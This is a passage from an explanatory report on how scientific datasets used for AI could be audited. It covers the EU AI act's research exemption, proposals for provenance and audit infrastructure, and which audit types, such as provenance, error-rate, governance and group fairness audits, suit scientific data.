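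A separate exemption covers research, testing and development of any AI system before it goes on the market or into service. It does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to exempt research.

Because of the word "solely", a developer that built a general chatbot for many purposes keeps its duties under the act even if a biologist uses the chatbot only for research. These duties include technical documentation for general-purpose models, which Schmidt and Blatt compare to their construction model.

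The research exemption also ends if a hospital starts using an experimental model to treat patients, or a company sells it as a medical device. If the model then counts as high-risk, its provider will have to meet the act's standards once those rules apply. The standards include procedures covering where the training data came from and how they were collected. A company building such a product from the stroke dataset would have to address where the data came from, a question many researchers ignored.

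However, a check at that stage comes late, because researchers may already have spent years building on the data, and the person who could explain the data may be impossible to find. The act also regulates AI systems and models, not repositories or datasets as such, so even without the research exemption it would not require an archive to investigate a suspicious deposit.

### Proposals for audited research infrastructure

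Norori and colleagues found that scientists don't consistently assess whether their data are ready for use with AI, although several tools exist for this. They recommend shared standards such as Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing machine learning datasets. They also suggest including machine-readable estimates of data quality, so that a program could warn a researcher who tried to combine a precise dataset with a very uncertain one.

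The International Science Council report mentions the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteers who audit the licences and attribution of datasets used for AI, though it does not call for compulsory audits. Researchers can use the group's audits to check whether a dataset's terms allow a particular use, but not whether its measurements are correct.

Ghosh proposes a more ambitious system for neuroscience. Repositories, analysis tools and computing services would exchange information in agreed formats, record provenance and make data access auditable. AI could flag missing provenance or suggest suitable tools, and the infrastructure would detect some of its own failures. Parts of this already exist. For example, the platform brainlife.io checks whether data are compatible with an analysis program before running it, and records how it produced each result.

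This would make audits much cheaper, because an auditor could trace a result back through several organisations without asking each for its files. But fabricated data in the right format would still pass a compatibility test. A system that corrects itself also needs people who can settle disputes about what is correct. Coordination costs money too, and Ghosh describes how an international body for sharing neuroscience data became much less effective when funding and policy priorities changed.

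Hanson and colleagues suggest the simpler step of publishing the errors that AI tools make, along with the remedies, and linking them to the affected datasets and papers. This would help with copied protein labels, because someone who found a wrong label could warn people using other labels that depended on it. They also want funders to require suitable repositories and pay for them without cutting research budgets.

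### Which audits suit science

Provenance audits suit almost any kind of scientific data. An auditor could pick records at random from a repository and try to trace each one to an original measurement, a simulation or a named source. The auditor would need access to laboratory records as well as the published file, because a depositor can invent a convincing description.

Measuring error rates works well when someone can establish the right answer. Specialists could relabel a random sample of images, or a laboratory could repeat some measurements, much as the engineering colleges did in the Gujarat pollution trial. For a unique event such as an eruption, auditors would have to compare records from different instruments.

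A governance audit suits repositories better than individual datasets. It can establish who must respond to a reported error, how quickly they respond, and whether users see a warning in the meantime. Users should have seen such a warning in the Murthy case.

Comparing outcomes between social groups suits only some scientific data, but it is essential for much medical research. More than 80% of participants in genetic studies have European ancestry, according to Norori and colleagues, so a model can score well on average and still work badly for other patients. Hanson and colleagues cite research showing that AI tools diagnose skin conditions less accurately in Black people than in white people, because the training data came mostly from white patients.

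Even with equal error rates, Indigenous communities may object to how researchers obtained or shared data about them. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are meant to give these communities more say. An auditor could check whether a repository follows the conditions a community has set, but only if the repository recorded them.

New York's impact ratio compares outcomes by race and sex, so it doesn't apply to protein structures or satellite images of polar ice. Auditors can still look for uneven errors across groups that matter scientifically. They could compare AlphaFold's accuracy on well-studied and little-studied proteins, or a climate model's accuracy in regions with many and few sensors. The little-studied groups matter most in these comparisons, but they are also the hardest to assess because they have the fewest measurements to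 check against.
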